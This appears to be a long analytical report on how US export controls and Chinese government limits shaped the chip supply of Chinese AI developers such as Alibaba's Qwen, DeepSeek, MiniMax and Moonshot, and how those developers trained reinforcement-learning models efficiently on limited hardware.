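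R1 probably doesn't explain all of these orders, because some companies were presumably stockpiling in case the H20 was banned next.

DeepSeek itself was serving its models on H800s. In early March 2025 it reported that V3 and R1 together had used about 1,800 of them on average over a day, and about 2,200 at the peak. That was about as many chips as DeepSeek had used to pretrain V3, and serving users required them every day. Because DeepSeek trained and served its models on the same type of chip, more use of the models left fewer chips for experiments. At night, when fewer people were using the models, it returned some of the chips to research and training.

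### The ban and the first reversal

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth or interconnect bandwidth, the two strengths that the 2023 thresholds had not restricted. Nvidia had designed the H20 for China, and it took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and for supplies it had committed to buy.

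The requirement stopped companies from adding H20s just as reasoning models were increasing the amount of text the companies had to generate. The US government was clearly responsible for the shortage over the next few months, because customers had been spending billions of dollars on the chip until the day the government imposed the requirement.

In July the government told Nvidia that it would grant licences after all, and BIS issued the first in August. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's August earnings call, American officials expected the government to receive 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales, but had not published a regulation requiring this. Nvidia thought it could ship $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if geopolitical issues subsided. But Asianet Newsable reported that the company had not yet resumed sales to China, even to the customers who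 had received licences.

The Chinese government was by then discouraging purchases. At the end of July its internet regulator had summoned Nvidia over alleged security weaknesses in the H20, which Nvidia denied, and officials urged companies to avoid the chip. Nvidia's H20 sales in the following quarter were only about $50 million, compared with $2 billion at the low end of its range. The company blamed geopolitics and stronger competition in China. Chinese developers therefore largely went without the H20 in the second half of 2025, even though the United States was willing to license it.

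### The January 2026 rule

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China in return for 25% of the revenue. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) carried out the first half of this in January. It replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports that meet a long list of conditions:

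- The chip must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, at 15,832 and 4,800, meets both limits. The B200 meets neither. The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when the rule came out.
- The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order for any of its advanced chips, or divert factory capacity from chips for American users.
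- The total processing performance exported to China and Macau must not exceed 50% of what the exporter has shipped to American customers for use in the United States, counted for the same product since its launch.
- An independent American laboratory must test a sample from every shipment, in the United States.
- Military and weapons users must not receive the chips or use them remotely, and neither may companies on the Entity List, the US government's list of foreign organisations that face special export restrictions.
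- The exporter must describe how the buyer will secure the chips and screen its customers, and must name any intended remote users from China and seven other places.

Every H200 has the same TPP, so the 50% cap works like a limit on the number of chips. If Nvidia had shipped a million H200s to American customers, it could sell up to 500,000 to China. The cap stops rising once American customers switch to newer chips.

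The testing requirement also helps the government collect its share of the revenue. Nvidia's chips are made abroad, so they must enter the United States for testing before they go to China. The day after BIS announced the rule, Trump imposed a 25% tariff on such chips when they pass through the country on their way to foreign customers, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* says the tariff may be a way around the American law that forbids the government to charge fees for considering export licences.

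Two of the conditions directly affect open-weight developers. One bars companies on the Entity List from buying licensed H200s or renting time on another company's, which excludes Z.ai, listed by BIS in January 2025. The other applies to buyers that rent out computing power, as Alibaba does. The exporter must verify that neither the buyer nor its cloud customers will transfer model weights trained on the chips to users not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. The rule has no exception for published weights. Read literally, it would let Alibaba use licensed H200s to serve Qwen but require it to get permission to train an open-weight version on them.

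For developers without these problems, the H200 is a much bigger improvement than more H20s would be. At peak speed, it processes prompts and trains models 6.7 times as fast as the H20, and it generates more text in the same time. A company could use it to relieve a shortage of computing power for either training or serving users.

### Licences without deliveries

The Chinese government responded by signalling that it would allow H200 purchases only in "special circumstances", according to investingLive's *US eases Nvidia H200 export rules to China under strict conditions* (2026). Roy (2026) reports in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* that David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said China was "rejecting" the chip.

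The Commerce Department nevertheless approved shipments of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies from December 2025 to May 2026, according to House Foreign Affairs Committee figures in AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). They included 150,000 for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. But in July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that exports of H200s to China had so far been "minimal", as AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reported.

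Companies may seek approval for more chips than they intend to buy, and approval does not oblige them to order any. Still, the gap between 879,000 approved chips and almost no H200 deliveries is too large for American licensing to explain. In the first half of 2026, the Chinese government limited deliveries more than American licensing did.

In July the Chinese government relented. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy some H200s if they applied and stated how many they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). The total might be less than 200,000, under a quarter of the number the United States had approved. The newspaper said the limits were meant to protect China's chip industry and address concerns about cybersecurity. Analysts cited by Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, thought the government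 wanted to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while still aiming for self-sufficiency. If they are right, the government had concluded that domestic chips could not yet meet developers' needs, and that the shortage was affecting training as well as serving.

By mid-August ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Ten thousand H200s are nearly five times as many chips as DeepSeek used to pretrain V3, and each is at least as fast. They were also only a tenth of the 100,000 that, by this account, the United States had cleared each company to buy. (The committee's figure for Tencent is higher.)

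The Chinese government wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland, but the January rule eased licensing only for users in China and Macau. A Chinese company that wanted H200s for its own data centre in Malaysia, for example, still faced a presumption of denial. Hong Kong satisfied both governments, since it lies outside the mainland's customs border but BIS treats it as part of China. Chinese regulators told companies that they could send the chips there, but Hong Kong does not have enough electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

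### How many chips reached Chinese buyers

Nvidia reports revenue but not how many chips it sells, so any count depends on an assumed price. The estimates below use $12,000 to $15,000 per H20 and $25,000 to $40,000 per H200. They count all the revenue as chip sales, although some of it may have come from other equipment.

| Period | Chip | Nvidia's sales to China | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|---|
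| Late January to April 2025 | H20 | At least $4 billion | At least 270,000 to 330,000 |
| May to July 2025 | H20 | None | None |
| August to October 2025 | H20 | About $50 million | About 4,000 |
| May to July 2026 | H200 | Under $890 million | Fewer than 36,000 |
| August to October 2026 | H200 and any other licensed Hopper chips | $2.4 billion | 60,000 to 96,000 |

The figure for May to July 2026 comes from Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), which put H200 sales to China-based customers at less than 1% of $89 billion in data-centre revenue. The $2.4 billion comes from a Reuters report, Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It was about 2% of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-centre revenue that quarter. The 20,000 chips that ByteDance and Tencent had received by August are too few to account for $2.4 billion, so either those two companies received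 more or other companies received some too.

At the midpoint of each range, the H200s sold between August and October 2026 had about 1.7 times the total processing power of the H20s sold in early 2025, but less than a third of the total memory bandwidth. The H200s were therefore more useful to companies that needed to train models, and the H20s to those that needed to generate text.

It is harder to say which open-weight developers benefited, because Nvidia does not name customers in its sales figures. Patel and colleagues believed in January 2025 that DeepSeek had ordered many H20s, and Chinese officials later included DeepSeek among the companies that could buy H200s, but neither account shows how many of either chip it received. Most of the known approvals and deliveries went to large cloud companies. Moonshot and MiniMax might gain access by renting from those companies, provided that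 the exporter had named the two developers as remote users.

Nvidia itself then stopped the shipments. In November 2026 its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had no current plans to ship more. According to Ya Libnan's report, she did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent.

Either government could have been the cause, but Nvidia also had commercial reasons to stop. In August Kress had told investors that the Hopper shipments were lowering Nvidia's profit margins, that memory prices were rising steeply, and that it expected to be short of supply until at least the end of its 2028 financial year. Every licensed H200 needs scarce memory that could go into a more profitable chip for customers elsewhere. The shortage may also have made it harder for Nvidia to certify, as the January rule requires, that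 sales to China would not delay any American order.

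## Alibaba's Qwen: customers and research competing for the same chips

Alibaba rents out computing power and also uses it to develop Qwen, so chips in use by customers are not available to its researchers. On 10 January 2026, shortly before the United States opened the H200 to licensing, Qwen's technical lead, Lin Junyang (Justin Lin), said publicly that delivery commitments were taking up most of his team's compute.

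### The AGI-Next summit

Lin was speaking at AGI-Next, a Beijing summit hosted by Tsinghua University and Z.ai. The moderator asked the panel how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. Lin put the chance at 20% and called that "already very optimistic", according to the abridged translation in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*. A separate translation, Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*, gives the same figure.

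Compute was one of Lin's main reasons. He estimated that the United States had 10 to 100 times as much. He said OpenAI and other American companies were putting a huge amount of theirs into research on the next generation of models, while his own team had little left after meeting delivery requirements. Lin didn't define "delivery", which presumably means running models for cloud customers and Alibaba's own products, and may also include training models to a customer's or department's deadline.

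His estimate of the gap was rough, but it is at least compatible with Nvidia's sales, since China accounted for only about 2% of the company's data-centre revenue between August and October 2026. However, that share leaves out Chinese chips, older Nvidia chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, and not all of the other 98% came from the United States.

Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, warned that the gap between Chinese and American models "might still be widening". He said open-weight releases had led some people to think China was ahead, but American companies keep most of their models closed. Tang was giving his impression of the capability gap and cited no measurement of it. In the Geopolitechs translation, he says only that the gap may not have narrowed.

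Tang also doubted that more compute alone would improve models much. He said a developer could increase its training data from 30 terabytes to 100, but without new ideas it might spend one or two billion for very little improvement. He wanted developers to pay more attention to how much capability they gained for each unit of investment.

Yao Shunyu, who had moved from OpenAI to Tencent, was more optimistic than Lin and thought China's chances were quite high. He named two bottlenecks: chip production, especially lithography (printing circuits onto silicon), and the software that developers need to use the chips. But he thought attitudes mattered more. In his view, Chinese researchers were very good at improving a method once someone had shown it worked, and could do so with few chips, but too few of them took on uncertain problems such as long-term memory. He also thought Chinese laboratories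 cared too much about benchmark rankings.

A chip shortage could cause some of the caution Yao described, because a team with little spare compute has good reason to drop the experiments most likely to fail. But Yao also blamed the business environment and culture, and Lin agreed that wealthy Chinese investors preferred safe bets. If they are right, more chips alone would not make Chinese laboratories bolder.

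Lin also saw an advantage in scarcity. "Rich" laboratories waste chips on models that turn out not to be useful, he said, while "poor" ones have to design their algorithms and computing systems to work efficiently together. In his talk earlier at the summit, he had given the example of his own team, which could not run every pretraining experiment on a model with 7 billion parameters. It used one with 1.8 billion instead, which takes about a quarter as much computation to train on the same text. Developers with plenty of chips also try out ideas on small models first. A junior colleague persuaded Lin to release the small model for students who had few chips of their own, and small models later became a large part of the Qwen family.

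### How serving takes chips from research

In a hypothetical example, a developer has 10,000 chips and needs 7,000 to serve users, which leaves 3,000 for research. Before training its next model, it wants to run 90 experiments, each using 200 chips for ten days. The final training run needs 120,000 chip-days, slightly more than DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used. User demand then rises by 20%, and the developer can't get more chips.

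| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Chips for serving | 7,000 | 8,400 |
| Chips for research | 3,000 | 1,600 |
| Time for the 90 experiments | 60 days | 113 days |
| Time for the final run | 40 days | 75 days |
| Total time to the next model | 100 days | 188 days |

A modest rise in demand almost doubles the time to the next model because research gets only what serving leaves over:

share of research chips lost = growth in serving × (serving chips ÷ research chips)

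Here, 20% × (7,000 ÷ 3,000) is about 47%. Research would have lost 20% of its chips if serving had begun with half of the total, and 80% if serving had begun with 80%. The trade-off is therefore most severe for a team in the position Lin described, with most of its compute already committed.

The developer could keep to its schedule, spend only the original 60 days on experiments, and finish 48 of the 90. It could still do the final run, but the researchers would have to choose the design with about half the evidence, and a good idea they had no time to test might wait until the following model. Outsiders who estimate the cost of the final run cannot see this loss.

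Better software can make up for some of the shortage. If each chip generated 20% more text, serving would need only 7,000 chips again. The developer can also lend serving chips to researchers at night, as DeepSeek did. Because the type of chip matters too, moving H20s from serving to pretraining research would gain less than the table implies.

American companies also have to divide their chips between customers and research, but a company can normally use the income from growing demand to buy more chips. Under export controls, a Chinese company may have the money and still be unable to buy the chips it wants. How well this describes Alibaba depends on how fast it could add chips.

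### Alibaba's spending and chip supply

Alibaba was investing to expand its supply. In February 2025 it announced that it would spend more than 380 billion yuan on AI and cloud infrastructure over three years, more than it had spent in the previous ten years (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*, on Tencent's news site). That is an average of about 32 billion yuan a quarter. Its capital spending in the third quarter of 2025 was almost the same, at 31.5 billion yuan.

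Alibaba's capital spending reached 67.8 billion yuan in the second quarter of 2026, up 75% from a year earlier, according to TechNode's *Alibaba’s AI spending lifts capex 75% as quarterly profit falls 76%* (2026). In the third quarter it was 50.5 billion yuan (about $7.5 billion), up 60%.

Alibaba's computing power probably grew more slowly than its capital spending. The company attributed the third-quarter increase partly to higher prices for chip components and partly to the timing of purchases, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴* (2026), an item on a Chinese financial news site. It was also buying more ordinary processors, which AI agents need to run software. But capital spending normally excludes rented computing, such as Alibaba's contracts with Megaspeed, a data-centre company based in Singapore.

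Money does not seem to have been the main limit. Alibaba raised about 80 billion Hong Kong dollars for AI by selling new shares in August 2026, and it held 488 billion yuan in cash and other liquid investments at the end of September, according to *AI生意正火，阿里却被迫重新盘算未来* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网). The spending was still a strain. Alibaba's cash outflows exceeded its inflows by 34.5 billion yuan in the third quarter, and its chief executive, Eddie Wu, did not expect cash flow to turn positive until the second half of 2028.

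Wu's remarks to investors also indicate a shortage. In November 2025 he said that Alibaba could not install servers fast enough to keep up with customers' orders. A year later he said that demand for computing power still exceeded supply. Alibaba's cloud revenue had just grown by 53%, but Wu expected growth of only 30% to 45% in the next financial year. He attributed the slower growth to the new American rule on computing power abroad, and said that Alibaba might also reduce its long-term goal of 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity. Sean (2026), an investment newsletter writer, concluded in *Alibaba Cloud* that the supply of chips, not demand, was limiting the business.

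Demand was clearly strong, with cloud revenue from customers outside Alibaba up 64%. Wu was also lowering a growth target and possibly a flagship building plan, which would hurt Alibaba if the chip shortage were only an excuse. He did have reasons to emphasize the shortage. A chief executive would rather blame slower growth on scarce chips than on a lack of customers. Alibaba's chip subsidiary, T-Head, has also filed confidentially for a stock-market listing, and investors will value it more highly if they expect foreign chips to remain scarce.

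His forecast is good evidence that American rules will limit Alibaba in 2027. It is weaker evidence about the shortage Lin described in January 2026. That was ten months before the new rule, and the Chinese government's resistance to H20 purchases was also limiting supply at the time.

### Who got the chips inside Alibaba

Some Qwen employees blamed Alibaba's allocation of computing power, as well as the export controls, for their shortage. On 4 March 2026 Alibaba's management held an emergency meeting with staff of Tongyi Lab, the division that develops Qwen. Cheng's *Alibaba scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead* reports that some employees asked why outside customers, including start-ups, could easily buy computing power from Alibaba Cloud while the company's own teams were short of it. Zhou Jingren, the cloud division's chief technology officer, acknowledged that the Qwen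 team had long worked with limited resources. He attributed the difference in access to "several historical factors" and said the company was working on a broader plan.

The employees' complaint is hard to reconcile with Wu's statement that Alibaba couldn't keep up with orders. Start-ups may have been renting small amounts of capacity, or older chips, while large customers had to wait. Either way, Alibaba was renting out chips that its own researchers wanted. The export controls may have reduced the total supply, but Alibaba's management decided how to divide it.

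Management had a strong financial reason to favour customers over research. Wu has said Alibaba can expect to recover its investment in AI computing within three years, according to 饶. Research experiments bring in no revenue by themselves, and many fail.

Alibaba's consumer products also needed chips. The company launched the Qwen app in November 2025 to compete with ByteDance's Doubao, which was approaching 200 million daily users by March. In the third quarter of 2026, the division that combines Alibaba's AI laboratory and its apps lost 10.5 billion yuan on revenue of 4.4 billion. The loss had tripled from a year earlier, which Alibaba attributed to investment in AI and the cost of running the app.

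The Qwen team also divided its resources among many models. It had released more than 400 since 2023, with a core staff of just over 100. ByteDance, which faced the same American rules, reportedly had close to 2,000 people in the equivalent team. Qwen insiders told 36Kr that limited computing capacity and infrastructure support had slowed work on new models. However, a narrower range would have left more compute for each model.

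All of these people had reasons to emphasise scarcity. A technical lead who describes a shortage in public puts pressure on his employer to provide more chips and makes his team's results look more impressive. The employees at the March meeting were in a dispute with management over a reorganisation. The summit was partly an appeal for support. Tang wanted the government to help free researchers from delivery work, and the moderator ended the panel by calling for more compute and capital. Zhou had less to gain, since he was answering for the company that had rationed the chips. His admission makes Lin's account of a shortage inside Qwen more credible, though it does not confirm Lin's estimate of the American lead.

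### Qwen after Lin

Lin had resigned the day before the meeting. According to CnTechPost's *Alibaba CEO reaffirms open-source AI strategy after exec departures* (2026), Wu accepted the resignation on 5 March, and several senior colleagues also left, including Yu Bowen, who led post-training. Zhou temporarily took charge of the laboratory, and Alibaba set up a group of executives to coordinate resources for its main models.

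The chip shortage may have contributed to Lin's departure, but other explanations are at least as plausible. The reorganisation would have split Qwen into separate teams for different stages of development, whereas Lin had been trying to bring teams together. An insider quoted in Yicai Global's *Qwen AI Head's Departure Is Linked to Intense Internal Race, Insider Says* pointed to competition between Alibaba's teams. Geopolitechs' *Inside the Stepping Down of Qwen’s Tech Lead* describes a conflict between the company's commercial goals and the team's technical ones. Some people at Alibaba also doubted the value of releasing models openly, a policy Lin had championed, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in 凤凰网's *千问前负责人另起炉灶，腾讯、高榕押注下一代智能体* (2026).

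In August Lin announced a start-up in Shanghai, Pragmatik Labs, which is developing AI agents to operate both software and physical machines. Its backers include Tencent and a state fund, according to *Qwen lead starts Pragmatik Labs with Shanghai state money* (Dina, 2026).

Alibaba kept releasing models without him. By August it had released Qwen 3.8-Max, its largest model up to then, which developers can customise. Qwen4-Max followed in September. The shortage had not stopped Qwen from training large models, but nobody outside the company knows which experiments the team had to give up.

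By November Alibaba was training the next Qwen on chips it had designed itself. Wu expected these chips to be fully capable of very large training runs by the first quarter of 2027, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). He said that T-Head's best chips would go first to Alibaba's own model development and to close partners. For serving models, the company would buy a wider range of chips, including other Chinese ones. This would give Qwen's researchers the priority that employees had asked for in March.

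It would also give Alibaba another chance at something Lin regretted missing. In 2021 its chip designers asked him whether AI models would still use the Transformer, the standard design for language models, in three years, because a new chip would take that long to develop. Lin couldn't tell them. He told the summit he wished he had pushed the chip team harder, since models still used the Transformer in 2026. T-Head's new chips are due to enter mass production in stages during 2027 and 2028.

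## Reinforcement learning on limited chips: MiniMax-M1, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi

Reinforcement learning competes with serving customers for chips more directly than pretraining does because, like serving customers, it consists mostly of generating text. Reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1 took only about 5% as many chip-hours as pretraining V3, but R1 learned mostly from self-contained questions. Over the next 18 months, Chinese developers began training models as agents, which use software tools to work through long tasks, and a single attempt at a task could run to 100,000 tokens or more.

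### Waiting for the slowest rollout

In each round of reinforcement learning, the model typically makes 8 to 16 attempts, called rollouts, at every problem. *Seer* (Qin, He and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Moonshot and Tsinghua University, reports that generating rollouts took 87% of the time in a round for Moonshot's Kimi K2. Adjusting the weights took 10%, and distributing the new weights took 3%. In two other workloads, rollouts took 63% and 84%.

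Rollouts are slow because the model writes one token at a time, as it does when answering users, and memory bandwidth is usually the main limit, according to *SortedRL* (2026). The H800 and H20 both had high memory bandwidth, and *BatchGen* (2026) reports running reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1 on just 16 H20s. The 2023 export rule therefore hindered rollouts less than it hindered pretraining, at least until the United States stopped H20 sales in April 2025.

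Memory size is a problem too. According to Qin and colleagues, the key-value cache of one long attempt can grow from a few hundred megabytes to tens of gigabytes, and an H800 has only 80 gigabytes. If the software starts too many attempts at once, it later has to discard some caches and recalculate them. If it starts too few, much of the memory is unused early in the round.

The chips also wait for one another. In the simplest form of training, no weights change until the last attempt has finished. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *TAILROLL*, give a lower bound for the time this takes:

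rollout time ≥ the larger of (total work ÷ number of engines) and (time for the longest attempt)

In a test with four engines (running copies of the model), the median attempt took 5 seconds, but one round lasted 94 seconds because of a single slow attempt. In every workload measured, the longest attempt determined how long the rollout took, and the engines were idle for 17% to 57% of that time. These tests used Huawei's Ascend chips, but Nvidia chips have the same problem.

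Agent tasks make the wait longer. *Heddle* (2026) describes a test in which the slowest attempt took more than four times as long as the median. In the R1 experiment on H20s, the last eight or fewer attempts, each longer than 40,000 tokens, took up 30% to 80% of the rollout time. At 50 tokens per second, a model needs about 8 minutes to write 25,000 tokens and 33 minutes to write 100,000.

More chips would do little to shorten those 33 minutes, because the model cannot generate a token until it has generated the previous one. Extra chips would let a developer attempt more problems in each round or run several experiments at once. Faster chips, such as the Blackwell generation that Chinese companies could not lawfully import, would shorten the wait.

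Better scheduling can recover some of the lost time. Qin and colleagues split attempts into pieces that can move between chips and use one early attempt at each problem to predict how long the others will be. Their software also uses other attempts at the same problem to guess the next few tokens, which the model can then check in a single pass. On 256 H800s, these methods produced 44% to 104% more text in the same time. If rollouts take 87% of a round, doubling their speed shortens the round by about 43%, so the same chips can complete about 77% more rounds.

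Some developers instead let training continue while the slowest attempts are still running. The model then learns partly from attempts by an older version of itself, which can make training less stable. This approach also doesn't remove the idle time. When Gholipour and colleagues allowed attempts to be up to two rounds old, the idle share in one workload rose from 17% to 27%, because the extra requests piled up on engines that were already busy. They did cut rollout time by 24% to 34% by moving attempts between engines and stopping the slowest in each group once enough others had finished.

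### MiniMax-M1

MiniMax released M1, an open-weight reasoning model, in June 2025. *MiniMax-M1* (2025), the company's technical report, states that the model's reinforcement learning took three weeks on 512 H800s, at a rental cost of $534,700. That is about 258,000 chip-hours at $2.07 each. DeepSeek's R1 had used 147,000 chip-hours on the same number of H800s.

M1 is a mixture of experts with 456 billion parameters, of which 45.9 billion are active. It reduces computation mainly in its attention layers, where the model relates each token to earlier ones. Ordinary attention compares every new token with all the previous ones, so the total computation grows with the square of the text's length. Lightning attention, which M1 uses in seven of every eight layers, replaces the growing record of past tokens with a summary of fixed size, so the computation per token in those layers stays the same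 however long the text becomes. Every eighth layer uses ordinary attention, which is better at retrieving exact details.

MiniMax calculated that M1 needs less than half as many operations as R1 to generate 64,000 tokens, and about a quarter as many to generate 100,000. M1 should need more operations than R1 for short answers, since it has 24% more active parameters. These counts are theoretical, and memory traffic usually limits generation more than arithmetic does, but a fixed-size summary also reduces the data that the chips must read.

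MiniMax also changed the training algorithm so that each batch of rollouts would teach the model more. The software adjusts the weights several times using the same batch, and after the first adjustment the model differs from the version that wrote the attempts. GRPO, the algorithm DeepSeek used for R1, therefore tracks a ratio for every token:

ratio = token's current probability ÷ its probability when the model wrote it

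If the ratio for a token in a successful attempt rises past a limit, GRPO ignores that token in later adjustments to prevent the model from changing too fast. But MiniMax found that this rule ignored words such as "However" and "Wait", which models often use when they start to reconsider their reasoning. These words were rare in the base model's output, so a small rise in their probability produced a large ratio. A rise from 1% to 3%, for example, gives a ratio of 3.

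MiniMax's algorithm, CISPO, caps the ratio but still trains on the token. In a test on competition mathematics with a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, it matched DAPO, a refined version of GRPO, in half as many training steps, which would roughly halve the number of rollouts. MiniMax did not publish the same comparison for M1, so CISPO's share of the saving in M1's training is unknown.

The $534,700 does not cover the model that MiniMax started from. Before reinforcement learning, the company trained an existing model on another 7.5 trillion tokens:

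6 × 45.9 billion × 7.5 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations

That is nearly two-thirds of the computation used to pretrain V3. At the speed V3's chips achieved, it would take about 1.7 million H800 hours and cost $3.3 million at $2 per hour, six times as much as the reinforcement learning.

MiniMax said the reinforcement learning had cost an order of magnitude less than it first expected. The company was advertising its efficiency, but the remark suggests it had considered a run costing about $5 million. If so, a lack of chips probably did not determine how long the actual run lasted. MiniMax may still have been short of chips for experiments or for a larger model.

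### DeepSeek-V3.2

DeepSeek put more compute into reinforcement learning with V3.2, which it released in December 2025. It reported that post-training compute was more than 10% of pretraining compute. V3.2 descends from V3, and if the comparison is with V3's original pretraining run, 10% is about 266,000 H800 hours, nearly twice R1's figure and slightly more than M1's. Post-training also includes fine-tuning, so reinforcement learning accounts for only part of that total.

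Like MiniMax, DeepSeek changed its attention layers to reduce the compute needed for long rollouts. A small component called an indexer quickly scores all earlier tokens, and the model applies full attention only to the 2,048 most relevant, according to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, an article in the newsletter Brewing Intelligence. That is about one in 63 tokens in a text of 128,000. The indexer still has to score every earlier token, so total compute falls by less than this ratio suggests.

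The larger budget coincided with strong results in reasoning. DeepSeek reported that V3.2-Speciale, a variant using more compute, reached gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and matched Google's Gemini 3 Pro in reasoning. But according to InfoQ (2026), its engineers conceded that V3.2 knew less about the world than the leading closed models, which they attributed to "fewer total training FLOPs". They planned to close the gap with more pretraining.

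Geopolitechs' *What DeepSeek V3.2 Really Tells Us* takes this as proof that compute still determines who leads in AI. DeepSeek's statement is good evidence that V3.2 had too little pretraining, since companies seldom volunteer such weaknesses. It is weaker evidence about the export controls, because DeepSeek did not say why it had used fewer operations, and reusing V3's pretraining also saved money and time.

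What a model knows also depends on factors other than compute. Moonshot's Kimi K2 used slightly less compute in pretraining than V3, but its base model correctly answered 35% of the short factual questions in the SimpleQA test, compared with 26% for V3's. K2 has 54% more parameters in which to store facts, and Moonshot had a model rephrase some of the training text so that K2 would learn more from it. The finished version of K2 scored 31% on SimpleQA, still below the 42% scored by OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

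### Kimi K2

Moonshot released K2 in July 2025. The model has 1.04 trillion parameters, about 32.6 billion of them active. Moonshot pretrained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, which the rule of thumb converts to 3.0 × 10²⁴ operations, compared with 3.3 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3.

According to Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2* (2025), the company used H800s in servers with network connections as fast as those in DeepSeek's cluster. The report does not give the number of chips, but at the speed V3's chips achieved, 2,048 H800s would have needed about 50 days to train K2. Moonshot designed the run to work on any multiple of 32 servers, or 256 chips, because the resources available often change. This would help a company that had to share its chips or rent them in varying numbers. It is also convenient for a company with plenty of chips, since the same setup works for small experiments and large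 runs.

In a Reddit question-and-answer session in November 2025, Moonshot staff said that their H800s were not as good as the best chips in the United States and that they had fewer of them. They also said they put every chip to good use, a claim that K2's design supports.

Moonshot saved computation partly through its choice of optimiser, the procedure that turns prediction errors into changes to the weights. The usual choice, AdamW, scales the change to each parameter separately. Muon treats each matrix of weights as a unit and balances the change across its directions. In Moonshot's earlier experiments, Muon produced substantially better models than AdamW for the same computation.

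Muon had a drawback in large models. The scores that attention layers use to compare tokens sometimes grew out of control, which can ruin a training run. Moonshot's version, MuonClip, checks the largest score in each attention head, one of the units that make these comparisons in parallel. If the score exceeds 100, the software shrinks the weights that produce it:

scaling factor = √(100 ÷ largest score)

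If a head's largest score reaches 400, the factor is 0.5. The score is a product of two sets of numbers, so halving the weights that produce each set brings the score back to 100. (Moonshot treats some components of the head slightly differently.) K2 completed its pretraining without any sudden jumps in prediction error, so Moonshot did not need to use chip-hours repeating parts of the run.

Moonshot also gave K2 384 experts in each layer, compared with V3's 256, though both models use eight per token. Moonshot's experiments indicated that adding experts this way reduces the computation needed to reach a given prediction error by about 13%. The company also halved the number of attention heads to 64. Keeping 128 would have lowered the prediction error by about 1% at most, but generating text at a length of 128,000 tokens would have taken 83% more operations. Long agent rollouts would have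 needed this extra computation throughout reinforcement learning.

K2's reinforcement learning resembles GRPO in comparing several attempts at the same problem. For each attempt it minimises

(reward − group's mean reward − τ × log(new probability ÷ old probability))²

Both probabilities are for the whole attempt, one under the model being trained and the other under the version that wrote it. Reducing this quantity makes above-average attempts more likely and below-average ones less likely. A larger value of the constant τ makes these changes smaller.

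Moonshot set a token limit for each type of task, and cut off and penalised attempts that exceeded it. It paused unfinished agent attempts at the end of a round and resumed them in the next, so that one slow attempt would not hold up all the chips. While an agent waited for a program to run, the chips worked on other attempts. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, K2 judged its own attempts. Like DeepSeek, Moonshot used the same chips in turn to generate attempts and adjust weights, and it could load new weights in under 30 seconds. It did not publish how many chip-hours this training took.

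### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced K3 in July 2026 and released its weights later that month. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as K2, and 104 billion of them are active for each token, according to the abstract of its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026). Each training token therefore takes about 3.2 times as much computation as it did for K2. Moonshot wrote in its launch announcement, also titled *Kimi K3* (2026), that changes to the design and training made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. By that measure, K3's methods could match a K2-style model with 40% of the computation.

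Three of every four attention layers in K3 use Kimi Delta Attention, which, like MiniMax's lightning attention, keeps a fixed-size summary of the preceding text. M1 has a higher proportion of such layers. Chen, Choudhari and colleagues (2026) explain in *Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* that the computation needed to generate a token in these layers stays constant as the text grows. However, serving software saves copies of the summary at intervals so that it can reuse earlier parts of a conversation, and those copies take up more memory as the conversation gets longer.

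This design matters for reinforcement learning because Moonshot trained K3 on agent tasks of up to a million tokens. At 50 tokens per second, writing a million tokens would take more than five and a half hours. Agents read the long outputs from their tools faster than they write, but Moonshot still had to save unfinished attempts and the state of the simulated computers the agents were using. The training used 51 million of these computers, according to *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, a commentary on the technical report.

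For K3, Moonshot also continued its work on Muon, using a version that adjusts each attention head independently. From fine-tuning onwards, it trained the model to work with 4-bit weights in the MXFP4 format, in which each group of 32 weights shares a scaling factor. If all 2.8 trillion weights use the format, they occupy about 1.5 terabytes, compared with 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. Chips then fetch less data for each token, in both rollouts and serving. K3 would still not fit on a server with eight H200s, which have 1.13 terabytes of memory in total. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 closely linked chips.

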